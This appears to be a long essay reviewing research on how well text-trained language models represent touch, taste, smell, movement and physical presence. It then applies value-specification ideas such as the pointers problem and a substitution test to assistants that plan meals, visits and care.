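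Conde and colleagues found that models scored considerably higher for taste and smell on the ordinary correlation than on the rank correlation. Xu and colleagues used the rank correlation, so their results probably understate how well models recover these two senses.

Some of the errors are real, however. People rate "lemon" 4.45 out of 5 for taste, and GPT-4o rated it 4.49, but Google's small Gemma 2 model rated it 0.01. Even on the more lenient measure, the eight models' ratings generally matched people's less closely on the senses than on the Glasgow scales. The models trained on images did no better than the others on vision. Hollander likewise found, in *Evaluating sensorimotor knowledge in large language models*, that models do poorly when given the original Lancaster instructions.

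### Missing knowledge or a bad question

A model that rates lemons at 0.01 for taste could surely write a paragraph about how sour they are, so its low score may mean that the question didn't elicit what the model had learned.

In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model that also accepts images, on people's ratings of 2,358 English words and tested it on another 1,572. Agreement with people, measured by RSA, rose from 0.192 to 0.724. The correlation with people's touch ratings rose from 0.32 to 0.83.

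The training did not include ratings of the test words, so the model must have drawn on something it already had. The improvement also carried over between languages. A version trained on Dutch ratings scored 0.577 on English words, and training on English ratings raised the score on Dutch words from 0.125 to 0.641. The Dutch training covered only the senses, yet agreement about parts of the body rose too, from 0.105 to 0.345.

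This suggests that much of the original gap came from how the model's knowledge was elicited, although the human ratings may have supplied some of that knowledge. The fine-tuned model could have learned from the ratings that tools involve the hand and applied this to tools it hadn't seen rated, much as a probe can learn where countries are. It would need to know which words name tools, but it wouldn't need to have learned how people use them from its original training text.

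Two of Wu and colleagues' results were weaker. The correlation for taste rose only from 0.36 to 0.56. They attribute this to the training data, in which most words score below 1 for taste, leaving little variation to learn from. They also used rank correlation, which penalises the model for misordering those words. Another version, trained on questions and answers instead of ratings, barely improved when asked for ratings and did no better than the original model on five of the eleven scales.

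That makes it risky to assume that better ratings lead to better behaviour elsewhere. If training on questions doesn't improve ratings, training on ratings might not help a model plan a better birthday dinner.

Giving models examples without retraining them seems to help less. In *How well do large language models mirror human cognition of word concepts?*, Hagihara and Miyazawa (2026) had four models rate 695 words that English-speaking children learn early, using 21 scales. In a follow-up, they gave the models people's ratings for 10% to 50% of the words and asked for the rest, but the examples made no clear difference.

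There is also some evidence from inside the models. Chlapanis and colleagues studied two small Gemma models with sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal state into many separate features that tend to respond to particular subjects. The smaller model's sensory ratings did not track people's, with an average correlation of −0.086, but the activity of some of its internal features did. On most of the scales they tested, sensory or otherwise, the best feature correlated with people's ratings at between 0.6 and 0.8. Picking the best of many features makes the match look closer than it is, but a gap that large suggests the model had learned more about the senses than it could express in ratings from 1 to 7.

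### Newer models

The models in Xu and colleagues' study are now more than three years old. Chlapanis and colleagues ran the nearest thing to a repeat on recent ones. Their 21 models rated how strongly 751 nouns relate to 14 things, including touch, taste and smell (as one scale), and self-motion. These are the correlations with people for six of the models, where "senses" is the average of five scales:

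| | Learned from images | Senses | Self-motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | yes | 0.889 | 0.189 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | yes | 0.868 | 0.393 |
| Qwen3 8B | no | 0.807 | 0.375 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | no | 0.729 | 0.495 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | yes | 0.300 | 0.557 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | no | −0.161 | 0.528 |

The sensory gap has mostly closed for the best models. Across all 14 scales, the best model's ratings correlated with people's at 0.76. The paper's main text estimates that ratings from two panels of people would correlate at 0.89, but its appendix gives about 0.78. If the appendix is right, the best model agrees with people almost as well as people agree with each other.

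Qwen3 8B, which was trained only on text, scored 0.807 on the senses, while a model of the same size and family that had also learned from images scored 0.300. This shows that a text-only learner can give good sensory ratings and that adding images doesn't guarantee them. It doesn't show that images do harm, because the two models' training also differed in other ways. Size made a big difference too. The 8-billion-parameter Llama was worse than useless on the senses, while the 70-billion-parameter one did well.

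These scores are still fairly easy to achieve. The nouns range from concrete to abstract, so a model can raise its score a lot just by rating a lemon as having a taste and a theory as having none. As with GPT-3.5's colours, a model can achieve a good correlation and still get finer distinctions wrong, such as whether a peach or a plum feels rougher.

Models also differ from people in what they mention when nobody asks about the senses. For abstract words, their mix of associations correlated with people's at 0.37 at best. They did better on 119 concrete words, scoring between 0.29 and 0.53, compared with at least 0.92 between groups of people. These results don't really support Chlapanis and colleagues' conclusion that the gap is specific to abstract words, so the same problem may affect food.

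### Smell

Smell tests can use real molecules. Makri, Minsky and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark for Assessing Olfactory Perception of Large Language Models*, put together 1,010 questions whose answers come from earlier research with people and from databases of odours. They tested 21 combinations of models and settings. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with an overall score of 64.4%. The best scores on some of the tasks were:

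| Task | Choices | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| whether a molecule has a smell | 2 | 92% |
| what it mainly smells like | 4 | 80% |
| which of two molecules smells more pleasant | 2 | 75% |
| which food or other source a set of odour molecules comes from | 4 | 80% |
| how similar two mixtures smell | 4 | 35% |

The sources in the fourth task included coffee, cheese, bread and mango. A model that identifies mango from its list of molecules can do what the food scientist in the earlier example could do before she had eaten a mango.

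Models did about 7 percentage points better on average when the question gave a compound's name than when it gave its structure. Structure can strongly affect smell. Carvone's two mirror-image forms, for example, smell of spearmint and caraway. Makri and colleagues infer that models mostly recall what people have written about named compounds and do little reasoning from chemistry. This reliance on recall would be a weakness in a perfumer's assistant asked about a new molecule, but it is expected in a learner that has only text, and it shows that the text contains a good deal about smell.

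Models' knowledge of smell is limited when it comes to mixtures. They seem to judge two mixtures as similar if the mixtures share molecules, but mixtures with no molecules in common can smell alike to people. When two similar-smelling mixtures shared many molecules, models were right about 85% of the time, but when the mixtures shared few, accuracy fell to nearly zero. Almost everything people enjoy smelling is a mixture, including coffee, bread and other people, so this failure is more serious than the number of questions about mixtures suggests.

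All the models scored between 70% and 75% on pleasantness, including text-trained Llama 3.3, which came last overall. So even the weaker models have learned roughly which smells people like on average. The test can't show whether they would recognise that a particular person loves the smell of durian, which most newcomers find disgusting.

English may be a poor language for learning about smell because it has few abstract smell words compared with a language like Jahai. Makri and colleagues ran one of their tasks in 21 languages, measuring how often a model ranked a description that fits a molecule above one that doesn't, where 0.5 is chance. Combining one model's answers across all the languages scored 0.828, compared with 0.778 for the best group of related languages.

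This is encouraging, but it doesn't test whether a richer smell vocabulary helps. The 21 languages don't include Jahai or any other small language known for its smell words. A language model also translated the descriptions from English, so the Korean and Swahili versions kept the English distinctions. English unsurprisingly came out best, since the descriptions began in English and models have read so much of it. A proper test would need a lot of writing in a language like Jahai, and such languages have very little.

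### Taste

Taste is hard to separate from smell, even in people's ratings. In *Chinese sensorimotor and embodiment norms for 3,000 lexicalized concepts* (2026), Mandarin speakers' ratings for the two senses correlated at 0.81. A model could do well on both scales just by recognising food words.

Finer sensory comparisons are harder for text-trained models. GPT-3.5's comparisons of flavours matched people's much less closely than its comparisons of the loudness of tones. A model can identify whether a word involves taste without representing which tastes are alike.

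Even the spelling of a word carries some information about taste. Gupta and colleagues showed 281 people made-up words and asked which ones suggested a particular sense or part of the body. They compared the choices with predictions from a network they had trained on word embeddings. Because the words were made up, the network could use only their form. Its predictions correlated with people's choices at 0.54 for taste, but at only 0.18 for smell and 0.16 for touch, neither of which was clearly better than chance. Spelling therefore seems to carry little of what text teaches about touch.

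### Touch

For touch, models seem most accurate about which things people can handle. On a scale of how easily the human body can interact with something, ratings from all four of Hagihara and Miyazawa's models correlated with people's ratings at more than 0.82. The models did equally well on a similar scale for a child's body. The two scales differ for things like fire, which an adult can use but a child should keep away from, so a model needs information about danger as well as size.

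Texture is more difficult. *RA-Touch* (2025) compares several models' descriptions of how surfaces feel. GPT-4V, which had learned from images as well as text, generally did better than openly available models of the same kind, but it struggled with fine texture. A model fine-tuned on touch data did better. It improved again when the researchers gave it ordinary photographs with new captions describing how the objects would feel, so part of what had been missing was written descriptions of texture.

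### Sensations inside the body

Hunger, warmth in the chest and a racing heart are part of many bodily goods, but results on these inner sensations conflict. In Xu and colleagues' study, GPT-4's ratings of inner sensation matched people's about as well as another person's did. In Hagihara and Miyazawa's study, at least two of the four models did poorly on inner sensation. The conflict may partly come from the choice of words. Hagihara and Miyazawa used a list of children's first words, many of which, like "truck" and "spoon", hardly involve inner sensation, so the rank correlation depends on the order of ratings close to zero.

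Which words a study includes also affects how important inner sensation looks. Inner sensation was the strongest sense for 39.1% of concepts in the Mandarin norms, whereas vision dominates the English Lancaster norms. The two lists contain different concepts, so this doesn't mean that Mandarin speakers feel more. But a researcher who tests a model on a list of mostly visible things will learn little about whether the model can represent being full, rested or calm.

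### Movement

Movement looks like the biggest gap. Xu and colleagues found the weakest agreement there, and the best recent models still do badly on self-motion. Xu and colleagues offer two explanations: people seldom describe their movements in writing, and movement depends more on having a body than colour does.

The tests may exaggerate the gap, though. People saw pictures of the five body parts when they made the Lancaster ratings, but Xu and colleagues described the body parts in words to all four models because GPT-3.5 and PaLM couldn't take pictures. Conde and colleagues left these scales out because of the pictures.

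The self-motion results are also odd. Ratings from Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of Google's strongest models at the time, correlated with human ratings at only 0.119, while those from the much smaller Gemma 3 12B, also from Google, reached 0.693. The larger model's low score is more likely due to a different interpretation of "self-motion" from the human raters' than to poorer knowledge of what moves.

Even a perfect score on the Lancaster scales would show little about why people enjoy moving. The scales can show that dancing involves the legs and torso, but they don't cover balance, effort, or the pleasure of landing a step on the beat, and no other rating study seems to.

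### Adding a sensor

If text leaves out how things feel, a sensor might supply it. *TouchBench* (Zeng, Kou and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a glove that has 132 pressure sensors and 5 sensors that measure finger bending. Five people wore the glove and a head-mounted camera while handling everyday objects. The researchers cut the recordings into 900 clips and wrote questions about them. The video showed some of the answers, such as how full a transparent bottle is, but not others, such as how full an opaque bottle is or how soft a pillow is.

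Four models that accept images compared pairs of clips. When the answer was visible they got 66.4% right, and when it was hidden they got 49.8%, which is no better than guessing. The researchers then summarised the glove's readings as 34 numbers, such as peak pressure and area of contact, and added them to the prompt as a line of text. These are the average scores on hidden properties:

| The model received | Comparing two clips (chance 50%) | Judging one clip (chance 48.4%) |
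|---|---|---|
| video | 49.8% | 50.2% |
| glove readings as text | 68.7% | 48.4% |
| both | 62.9% | 51.1% |

None of the models had trained on this glove's readings, but they could use them, presumably because they had learned that a full bottle is heavier than an empty one and takes a firmer grip. Fine-tuning one of the models, Qwen3.5-9B, on the readings did not improve its score from the readings alone, which was 69.7% before and 69.4% afterwards. Fine-tuning did help it combine the readings with video, which raised its score to 73.1%, compared with 67.4% for a version fine-tuned on video alone.

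The right-hand column shows what the models couldn't do. They could often tell which of two bottles was fuller, but not whether a single bottle was full. They had the relation between pressure and weight without knowing how much pressure counts as a lot. People learn this by lifting things, and a few labelled examples from the same glove and the same hand might be enough to teach it to a model. (Fine-tuning on four of the participants didn't help the model judge single clips from the fifth by glove readings alone, perhaps because people grip things differently.)

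A model can fail to learn from a useful signal in its training data. Xie and Alanwar fine-tuned a robot's control model on scenes that contained a visual tag identifying the task in every frame. The model never learned to use the tag, because the spoken or written instruction already identified the task. The same could happen with touch. If a robot's training data always includes the word "hug" when someone hugs it, the word may be enough to predict everything the robot has to do next, and the model may never learn to use the pressure on its pads. Zeng and colleagues avoided this problem by asking about things that only the glove could detect.

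## What follows for touch, food, movement and physical presence

A system can describe bodily goods well if it represents how they relate to one another. But a system that arranges people's meals, visits or care has to protect those goods, which requires it to identify the right one, estimate how much it matters, and predict which substitutes would fail.

If a woman has had dinner with her sister every Thursday for thirty years, an assistant that manages her calendar needs to represent the good as dinner with her sister, so that it can move the dinner to Friday but won't invite someone else instead. It should also represent that she would cancel a holiday before giving up these dinners, and that she would accept a restaurant in place of her kitchen but not a phone call in place of the meal.

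### Pointing at what someone values

Picking out the right thing is hard, as John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, explains in *The Pointers Problem* (2020). He imagines an AI that learns what people want by showing them pictures of possible worlds and asking them to rank the worlds. In one world, a genocide is taking place in a distant country. Most people won't notice it in the pictures unless the AI already knows that it is worth showing. If a few pictures include mass graves, probably from news reports, people will rank that world low, but the AI may learn only that they don't want genocides to be reported in the news.

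People want genocide not to happen, which is different from wanting not to hear about it. So an AI should aim at the real state of the world rather than people's beliefs about it. But the things people value, such as trees, friends and happy strangers, depend on how they divide up the world, and some of those things may not exist. Wentworth asks what an AI should do for someone who values the happiness of ghosts.

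He makes this precise by treating a person as an ideal reasoner with a model of the world. Some variables in the model are observations, such as the light reaching the person's eyes. Most are latent variables, which the person has to infer, such as whether a smiling friend is really happy. If *X* stands for the latent variables and *u* for how much the person values each state of them, the person chooses the action *a* that maximises

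E[*u*(*X*) | *a*],

the expected value of *u* given that action. The AI has its own model, with its own variables *Z*. To help, it needs some function *f* for which *f*(*Z*) corresponds to *X*. The pointers problem is to find that function, if there is one, and to explain what "corresponds" means.

In the woman's model, "being with my sister" is a variable. The assistant's variables might be calendar entries, locations, minutes of conversation and money spent. If the assistant matches "being with my sister" to minutes of conversation, it will rate a long phone call above a quiet dinner.

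Watching what the woman does may not correct the mistake, because many different sets of values fit the same behaviour. She may have kept up thirty years of dinners because she loved her sister's company, the cooking, the walk there or having a fixed routine. These have always come together, so she has never had to choose between them. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025), Paul de Font-Reaulx points out that people care about much more than their actions can show, and an AI has to predict the rest from a limited sample.

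A good language model can probably interpret "dinner with my sister" correctly. Wentworth accepts that many human concepts pick out real patterns. Even an alien could notice that there are trees, because examining one tree helps to predict what others are like. But a model that interprets the phrase correctly could still plan with different variables. The phrase may also leave out what the woman values most about the dinners, which she may never have put into words. Koepke and colleagues found that text-trained models agree with image models much more about broad categories than about fine detail, so a learner might represent "dinner" well and still miss the difference between two dinners.

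### A substitution test

A simple way to check for such mistakes is to change one feature of a good and ask whether the learner would notice the loss. Let *G* be the good, and *G*\* the same good with one feature removed or replaced. The person loses

*V*(*G*) − *V*(*G*\*),

while the learner expects a loss of

*V*′(*G*) − *V*′(*G*\*).

The learner passes this substitution test if the two numbers are about equal. It doesn't need to know what the good feels like, so Mary could pass a test about red sunsets without leaving her black-and-white room.

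If the learner's description leaves out the feature that changed, *G* and *G*\* have the same description. *V*′ then gives them the same value, so the expected loss is exactly zero, however accurate *V*′ is about everything the description includes. Even a tiny saving can then decide the choice. For example, an assistant that doesn't track whether food is hot will switch to a caterer who delivers it cold if that saves 20 pence a meal.

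Searching harder can make this worse. If an assistant compares a thousand caterers instead of two, it is more likely to find one who saves money by dropping something the assistant doesn't track. This is an example of Goodhart's law, roughly that a measure stops being a good guide once someone optimises for it. Abram Demski's follow-up to *The Pointers Problem* takes the law to imply that an approximate value function is almost never good enough. That seems too strong for an assistant choosing among a few arrangements that people already use and like, but it is a good reason to worry about an assistant that invents new ones.

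As an example of how the test works, the table groups some features of a shared meal by how often people seem to write about them. The grouping is illustrative and isn't based on word counts.

| Feature | A replacement | In ordinary writing |
|---|---|---|
| dishes | stew instead of roast lamb | common, as in recipes and menus |
| nutrients | less protein | common, as in labels and diet advice |
| occasion | a normal Tuesday instead of a birthday | common, as in novels and letters |
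| texture | the same lamb, puréed | less common outside cookery writing |
| pace | 15 minutes instead of an hour | rare |
| warmth | the same food, lukewarm | rare, except in complaints |
| people in one room | the same people on a screen | rare, until people can't meet |

An assistant that planned meals using only the top three rows could serve a man lukewarm puréed lamb on his birthday, give him 15 minutes to eat it and have his family join by video. It would count none of these changes as a loss, because its records would still list roast lamb, enough protein and a birthday.

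If someone described this dinner to a current language model and asked whether it was a good birthday, the model would surely answer no. The danger is that nobody asks, because the system plans with a short list of things that are easy to record. The missing features may be in its training text, but they help only if they affect the plan.

### Touch

Writing about touch mostly concerns who touched whom and what it meant. Novelists seldom mention how fast a hand moved, although speed affects how pleasant a caress feels. On average, people find a soft brush on the forearm most pleasant when it moves at 1 to 10 centimetres per second.

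Nerves may be part of the explanation. Thick, fast nerve fibres let people tell wool from silk and feel where something is touching them. Hairy skin also contains thin, slow fibres called C-tactile fibres. *Coding of pleasant touch by unmyelinated afferents in humans* (2009) reports that these thin fibres respond most at the stroking speeds people like best, whereas the thick ones don't. *C‐tactile afferents* (Birznieks, 2025) reports that C-tactile fibres can make up as much as 40% of the fibres researchers encounter in some forearm nerve branches, and that they respond best to gentle stroking at skin temperature.

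C-tactile fibres don't produce a distinct conscious sensation, so nobody could have discovered them by attending to a caress and describing it. Patients who have lost their thick fibres but kept the thin ones report only a vague feeling when someone strokes them. Pawling, Cannon and colleagues (2017) conclude in *C-tactile afferent stimulating touch carries a positive affective value* that asking people is of limited use for measuring what these fibres contribute.

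The pleasure of a caress seems to depend on more than the signal from C-tactile fibres. In *Aβ-CT Affective Touch* (2023), Case, Madian and colleagues temporarily blocked the thick fibres in one arm while leaving the thin ones, including C-tactile fibres, working. In five people, the average rating for slow brushing fell from 43.6 to 3.4, on a scale from −100 (extremely unpleasant) to 100 (extremely pleasant). Ratings for the other arm also fell, from 43.8 to 16.0, perhaps because the tight cuff that blocked the fibres was painful. The researchers therefore ran a second study with 24 people and a gentler method. Across the two studies, blocking the thick fibres nearly eliminated the pleasantness of both slow brushing and deep pressure, which the researchers compare to hugs and massage.

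The thin fibres therefore don't seem to be enough for conscious pleasure, at least at the moment of touch. *Touch, temperature, and relief* (2026) argues that pleasantness begins at the skin but also depends on how the brain later interprets the signals in light of context, memory and expectations.

The average person is also a poor guide to an individual. *Individual Variability of Pleasantness Ratings to Stroking Touch Over Different Velocities* (2021) pooled data from 127 people and found the usual preference for medium speeds in the group as a whole, but in only 42% of individuals. By contrast, *Modeling affective touch pleasantness across skin types at the individual level* reports a stable pattern within individuals, so how much people differ is still an open question. Preferences can also change within a session. *Rapid and Unpredictable Shifts in Perceived Pleasantness of Continuous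 Affective Touch* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which people gradually came to like gentle strokes less over 50 minutes of brushing.

A text-only learner can read all of this research. *Simulating the psychological and neural effects of affective touch with soft robotics* (2024) even specifies the speed, force and temperature of the ideal caress. The learner might conclude that a machine built to this specification could replace a person.

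Packheiser, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) provide the best evidence on that question, in *A systematic review and multivariate meta-analysis of the physical and mental health*. They combined 137 studies that compared people or newborns who received touch with others who didn't. These are the average benefits for the older group, which was mostly adults, in standard deviations:

| | Touch from people | Touch from objects or robots |
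|---|---|---|
| physical health | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| mental health | 0.58 | 0.34 |

This comparison is close to a substitution test. A learner that tracked only physical outcomes, such as blood pressure, would detect no loss when a machine replaces a person, even though about two-fifths of the mental health benefit is lost. However, the comparison is mostly between different studies, which may have differed in other ways. Smaller studies also tended to report larger effects, and people always know whether someone is touching them, which could influence how they say they feel.

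A learner could also make a less obvious mistake with the same data, by equating the value of touch with its health benefits. Adults benefited about as much from the touch of a health professional (0.50) as from that of a partner, relative or friend (0.51), though newborns benefited more from a parent's touch (0.69) than from a stranger's (0.39). An assistant that made this mistake could conclude that a weekly massage fully replaces a spouse's touch.

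The pleasure of touch depends on the relationship more than these health benefits seem to. *Hedonic and autonomic responses in promoting affective touch* reports that 18 people in an experiment found it more pleasant to stroke their partner than a stranger. Stroking also added to the pleasure of eye contact with a partner, but not measurably with a stranger. In *Propensity to trust shapes perceptions of comforting touch* (2024), people judged comforting touch between two humans to be more pleasant than touch between a human and a robot, although the gap was smaller for those who tend to trust technology.

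### Food

People describe what they ate far more readily than how it felt in the mouth. They use words like "crisp" and "creamy", but they tend to treat texture as a fixed part of the food and often don't mention it. Yet texture is one of the main reasons they reject foods. It is also relatively understudied, according to Katsikari and Varela-Tomasco in *Individual differences in sensitivity to texture as drivers of food preferences*.

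Every day, hospitals and care homes mince or purée meals and thicken drinks for the many people who have trouble swallowing safely. This changes the texture but leaves the dish and most of the ingredients the same, so a learner that described meals by their dishes and ingredients would predict little loss.

According to *Use of modified diets to prevent aspiration in oropharyngeal dysphagia*, half to two thirds of patients don't follow the recommended diet, and some sneak ordinary food and drinks. Some have refused thickened drinks in their advance directives, which set out what medical care they would accept if they could no longer decide. People on puréed food complain about how it looks, tastes and feels, and some report that eating becomes a matter of "necessity and hunger".

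The effect on health is harder to isolate. Wu, Miles and Braakhuis (2021), in *Texture-Modified Diets, Nutritional Status and Mealtime Satisfaction*, reviewed 26 studies and found that people on these diets were generally more likely to lose weight or be malnourished. Lost pleasure is only one possible cause, because people who need purée are often sicker to begin with, and kitchens usually dilute its nutrients by adding water.

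Some kitchens mould the purée back into the shape of the original food or control its consistency more carefully. The review found that such changes, sometimes combined with extra nutrients, helped people's weight and enjoyment, but the studies were small. One served shaped purée to just 18 care home residents. *It's No Choking Matter!* (2026) gives embarrassment as another reason that people tolerate modified food badly. Better nutrients or texture would not necessarily remove that embarrassment.

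Caregivers' reports can leave out what patients lose when their food is changed. In *Analysis of Quality of Life and Nutritional Status in Elderly Patients*, every caregiver reported that their relative's quality of life had improved since starting to take a thickener. Yet patients on puréed food averaged 71.3 on a questionnaire about living with swallowing problems, compared with 85.2 for those on minced or ordinary food, where a higher score is better. The caregivers may still have been right, because thickener may have made their relatives safer and better off overall. The patients on purée may also have had worse swallowing problems, which could explain their lower scores. But a learner that had only the caregivers' reports would learn little about how eating had changed for the patients.

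The father who loved durian can no longer swallow solid food. These findings give a text-only learner good reason to doubt that durian purée will please him as much as the fruit did, but it can't tell from them whether he would most miss the texture or opening the fruit with his brother.

A food also becomes less pleasant as someone eats it, compared with foods they haven't eaten, an effect called sensory-specific satiety. Chaaban and Andersen (2021), in *Sensory Specific Desires*, gave 85 people a meal that was sweet, salty or both. Afterwards, the participants wanted foods with a similar taste less, while their desire for foods with other tastes stayed the same or increased. *Savoring Satiety* (2025) mentions a suggestion that the effect evolved to make people eat a more varied diet.

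A fixed list of favourites can lead to a bad menu. Suppose a woman's pleasure would be 9 out of 10 for a first chocolate mousse, 5 for a second, and 6 for an apple after the first mousse. A mousse and an apple are worth 9 + 6 = 15 to her, and two mousses are worth 9 + 5 = 14. An assistant that records only "mousse 9, apple 6" calculates 9 + 9 = 18 for two mousses and 15 for a mousse and an apple, so it orders two mousses.

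People often write that they are full but still have room for dessert, so a text-only learner can learn that appetite depends on what someone has just eaten. The assistant's mistake is to store the value of a food as one number. Wilkinson and Brunstrom (2016) note in *Sensory specific satiety* that most researchers explain the effect by habituation, a basic process in which people respond less to something repeated. If those researchers are right, the effect can change what people enjoy without their noticing, and they may not think to mention it when they list their favourite foods.

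### Movement

People can touch their noses with their eyes shut and climb stairs without watching their feet because of proprioception, the sense of where the parts of the body are and how they are moving. Case and colleagues note that some of the thick nerve fibres that carry touch also carry proprioceptive signals. Hardly anyone writes about proprioception while it is working. A runner's diary records the distance, the time, the weather and perhaps a sore knee, but not the thousands of small adjustments that kept the runner upright.

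Ratings of words don't fill this gap, because the Lancaster scales leave out balance and bodily position. Pictures may not help much either. In the data that Xu and colleagues used, people's ratings of how much a concept involves the torso are almost unrelated to their ratings of how much it involves vision (a correlation of 0.02). GPT-4, which had learned from images, matched people's torso ratings better than GPT-3.5 did, but Gemini matched them worse than Google's text-trained PaLM.

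The claim that a text-only learner would undervalue movement rests mostly on argument. For example, an assistant might cancel a man's weekly dance class and buy him an exercise bicycle. He would burn the same number of calories, his heart would beat just as fast, and he would save the journey to the class. But he might lose the pleasure of moving in time to music, getting a difficult turn right, or feeling a partner respond when he shifts his weight. To find out how much each of these matters to him, someone would have to change one at a time, for instance by giving him the same steps without a partner.

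Another likely mistake is to treat movement only as a way of getting somewhere. Suppose an old woman walks slowly to the dining room every evening, holding the rail. A wheelchair would be faster and probably safer. If the assistant represents the walk as a six-minute delay before dinner with some risk of falling, it will recommend the wheelchair. It may be right if she finds walking painful or frightening. But if the walk is the only part of the day when she still moves under her own power, using the wheelchair would take away something she loves.

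Text has one advantage for learning about movement, because people write a great deal about abilities they are losing or have lost, as in memoirs of illness and accounts of learning to walk again. Reporting bias helps the learner here, since losing an ability makes it worth mentioning. Such writing can teach a learner that walking has value beyond getting somewhere, but it is less likely to show how much a particular person cares about her walk.

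### Physical presence

When two people sit together and hardly speak, they leave little text behind. A daughter might visit her father for two hours, talking with him for ten minutes and watching the birds with him for the rest. A transcript of the visit could be identical to that of a ten-minute phone call, so an assistant that learned about visits from messages and transcripts might treat the other 110 minutes as wasted.

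Video is harder to judge as a substitute because it keeps voices and faces, but it still changes a good deal. On most devices the camera is above the screen, so someone who looks at the other person's eyes appears to be looking down. People on a call can't share food, smell the same kitchen or put a hand on each other's arm. A call also tends to need conversation to keep it going, whereas people in the same room can spend time together without talking or doing anything.

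Experiments give some support to the idea that being in the same room matters. Bender and Koller describe infants who learned to tell Mandarin sounds apart when they heard a live speaker, but not when they heard recordings. This doesn't show whether adults enjoy a visit more than a video call, because the result concerns learning, and a recording can't respond to a child as a person on a call can.

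Company might explain part of the difference in mental health benefits between human touch and touch from objects. A person who touches someone is also in the room, while a robot or a weighted blanket can work without anyone there. Packheiser and colleagues considered another explanation, skin-to-skin contact. Among people touched by other people, the mental health benefit was 0.41 standard deviations larger with skin contact than without it. However, few studies of human touch lacked skin contact, so the estimate was uncertain enough to be compatible with no difference. Either explanation could be true, or both.

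Text has become a better source on physical presence in recent years. During the coronavirus pandemic, huge numbers of people had to replace visits, funerals and birthday parties with video calls, and many of them wrote about what was missing. A learner trained on that writing should know that people often find calls a poor replacement for visits. But people also wrote that calls were a lifeline. Whether a call is a good substitute depends on what it replaces, and for someone whose family lives abroad, the alternative may be no contact at all.

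### What science, questions and sensors can add

Optimists can reply that much of this is a problem with ordinary writing, and that scientists measure and report things that novelists leave out. A learner that has read about C-tactile fibres, for example, knows something about caresses that nobody could have learned just by being caressed. A capable system can also ask people what they want, let them decide, try things out, and use sensors to collect data that nobody wrote down.

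This reply is largely right. The research on puréed food gives a text-only learner better information about the loss of texture than most healthy people have. The assistant would avoid many of the mistakes in these examples by asking, "Would you rather walk to dinner or take the wheelchair?"

But scientists can record only what they think to measure and have the means to measure. Researchers described C-tactile fibres in humans about 20 years after the thick touch fibres, because C-tactile fibres are so thin that recording from them is extremely difficult. Birznieks recounts that researchers then studied them for over 35 years without noticing their connection to hairs, even though they had found them mainly in hairy skin. In 2025, a study found that all 15 fibres tested responded when someone gently moved a hair. Before that, a text-only learner could not have read about this connection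 in humans, although it might have guessed it from studies of animals.

Questions have a similar limit, because someone describing their favourite foods may not mention texture unless the assistant asks. A general question can sometimes get round this, since a person can prefer last week's arrangement without knowing why. If the assistant alternates visits and video calls for two months and asks the father each Sunday how his week has been, it could detect a loss that neither of them can name. But someone still has to suspect that the change matters enough to ask about it, and the father might say the calls are fine because he doesn't want to be a burden.

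Deferring to people fails if the assistant controls what they see. In Wentworth's example, people honestly rank possible worlds from pictures, but the pictures leave out a genocide. *The Pointers Problem Distilled*, a shorter account of the same idea, warns that an AI relying only on people's rankings will optimise for people's estimates of their values rather than the values themselves. Similarly, a daughter who approves the residents' meal plan from a list of dishes and prices has not approved lukewarm food, because the list didn't mention temperature. She needs to be able to visit at dinner time, and the residents need to be able to complain and get the old menu back.

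Sensors help with the features someone has chosen to measure. A thermometer would catch the lukewarm lamb, and a camera could show that the man had 15 minutes to eat it. But a step counter would record both the dance class and a walk round a car park as steps. More step data would make the assistant more confident but no better at telling the two activities apart.

### Leaving room for what is missing

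These remedies work best in a system that treats its own description of a good as incomplete. Suppose the assistant is considering a replacement that would bring a benefit *b*, such as saved money or time. If it assumes that its description is complete, it makes the change whenever

*b* > *L*′,

where *L*′ is the loss it expects from the features it knows about. A more careful assistant adds an allowance *r* for features it doesn't know about, and makes the change only if

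*b* > *L*′ + *r*.

An assistant can estimate *r* from its own record. Suppose it replaced visits with calls in ten earlier cases, expecting people to lose 2 points on some scale, and their later ratings showed an average loss of 7. It underestimated the loss by 5, so its allowance should be about 5. If the next replacement had a benefit of 6 and an expected loss of 2, the assistant would go ahead without the allowance. With it, the estimated loss rises to 7, which exceeds the benefit, so the assistant would keep the visit or ask first, even without knowing what the calls lacked.

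This rule rests on an argument, not an experiment, and there is a serious objection to it. An assistant that always allows for hidden losses might never change anything. It could keep serving someone a meal they have disliked for years, in case the meal has some unknown merit. The existing arrangement can also have hidden drawbacks. For example, a woman who has eaten with her sister every Thursday for thirty years might be relieved to stop.

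The allowance should therefore be larger when people have freely chosen an arrangement and kept it despite having alternatives. Their choice is evidence that the features nobody can list are good on balance. It is much weaker evidence when a hospital or a relative made the choice, or when lack of money forced it. The allowance should also be larger for changes that are hard to undo. If the assistant replaces one Thursday dinner with a call because the sister has a cold, the sisters can have dinner again the following week. But if it persuades the woman to move to a cheaper flat two hours away because the sisters can always talk by video, it may not find out what the dinners were worth until the move is hard to reverse.
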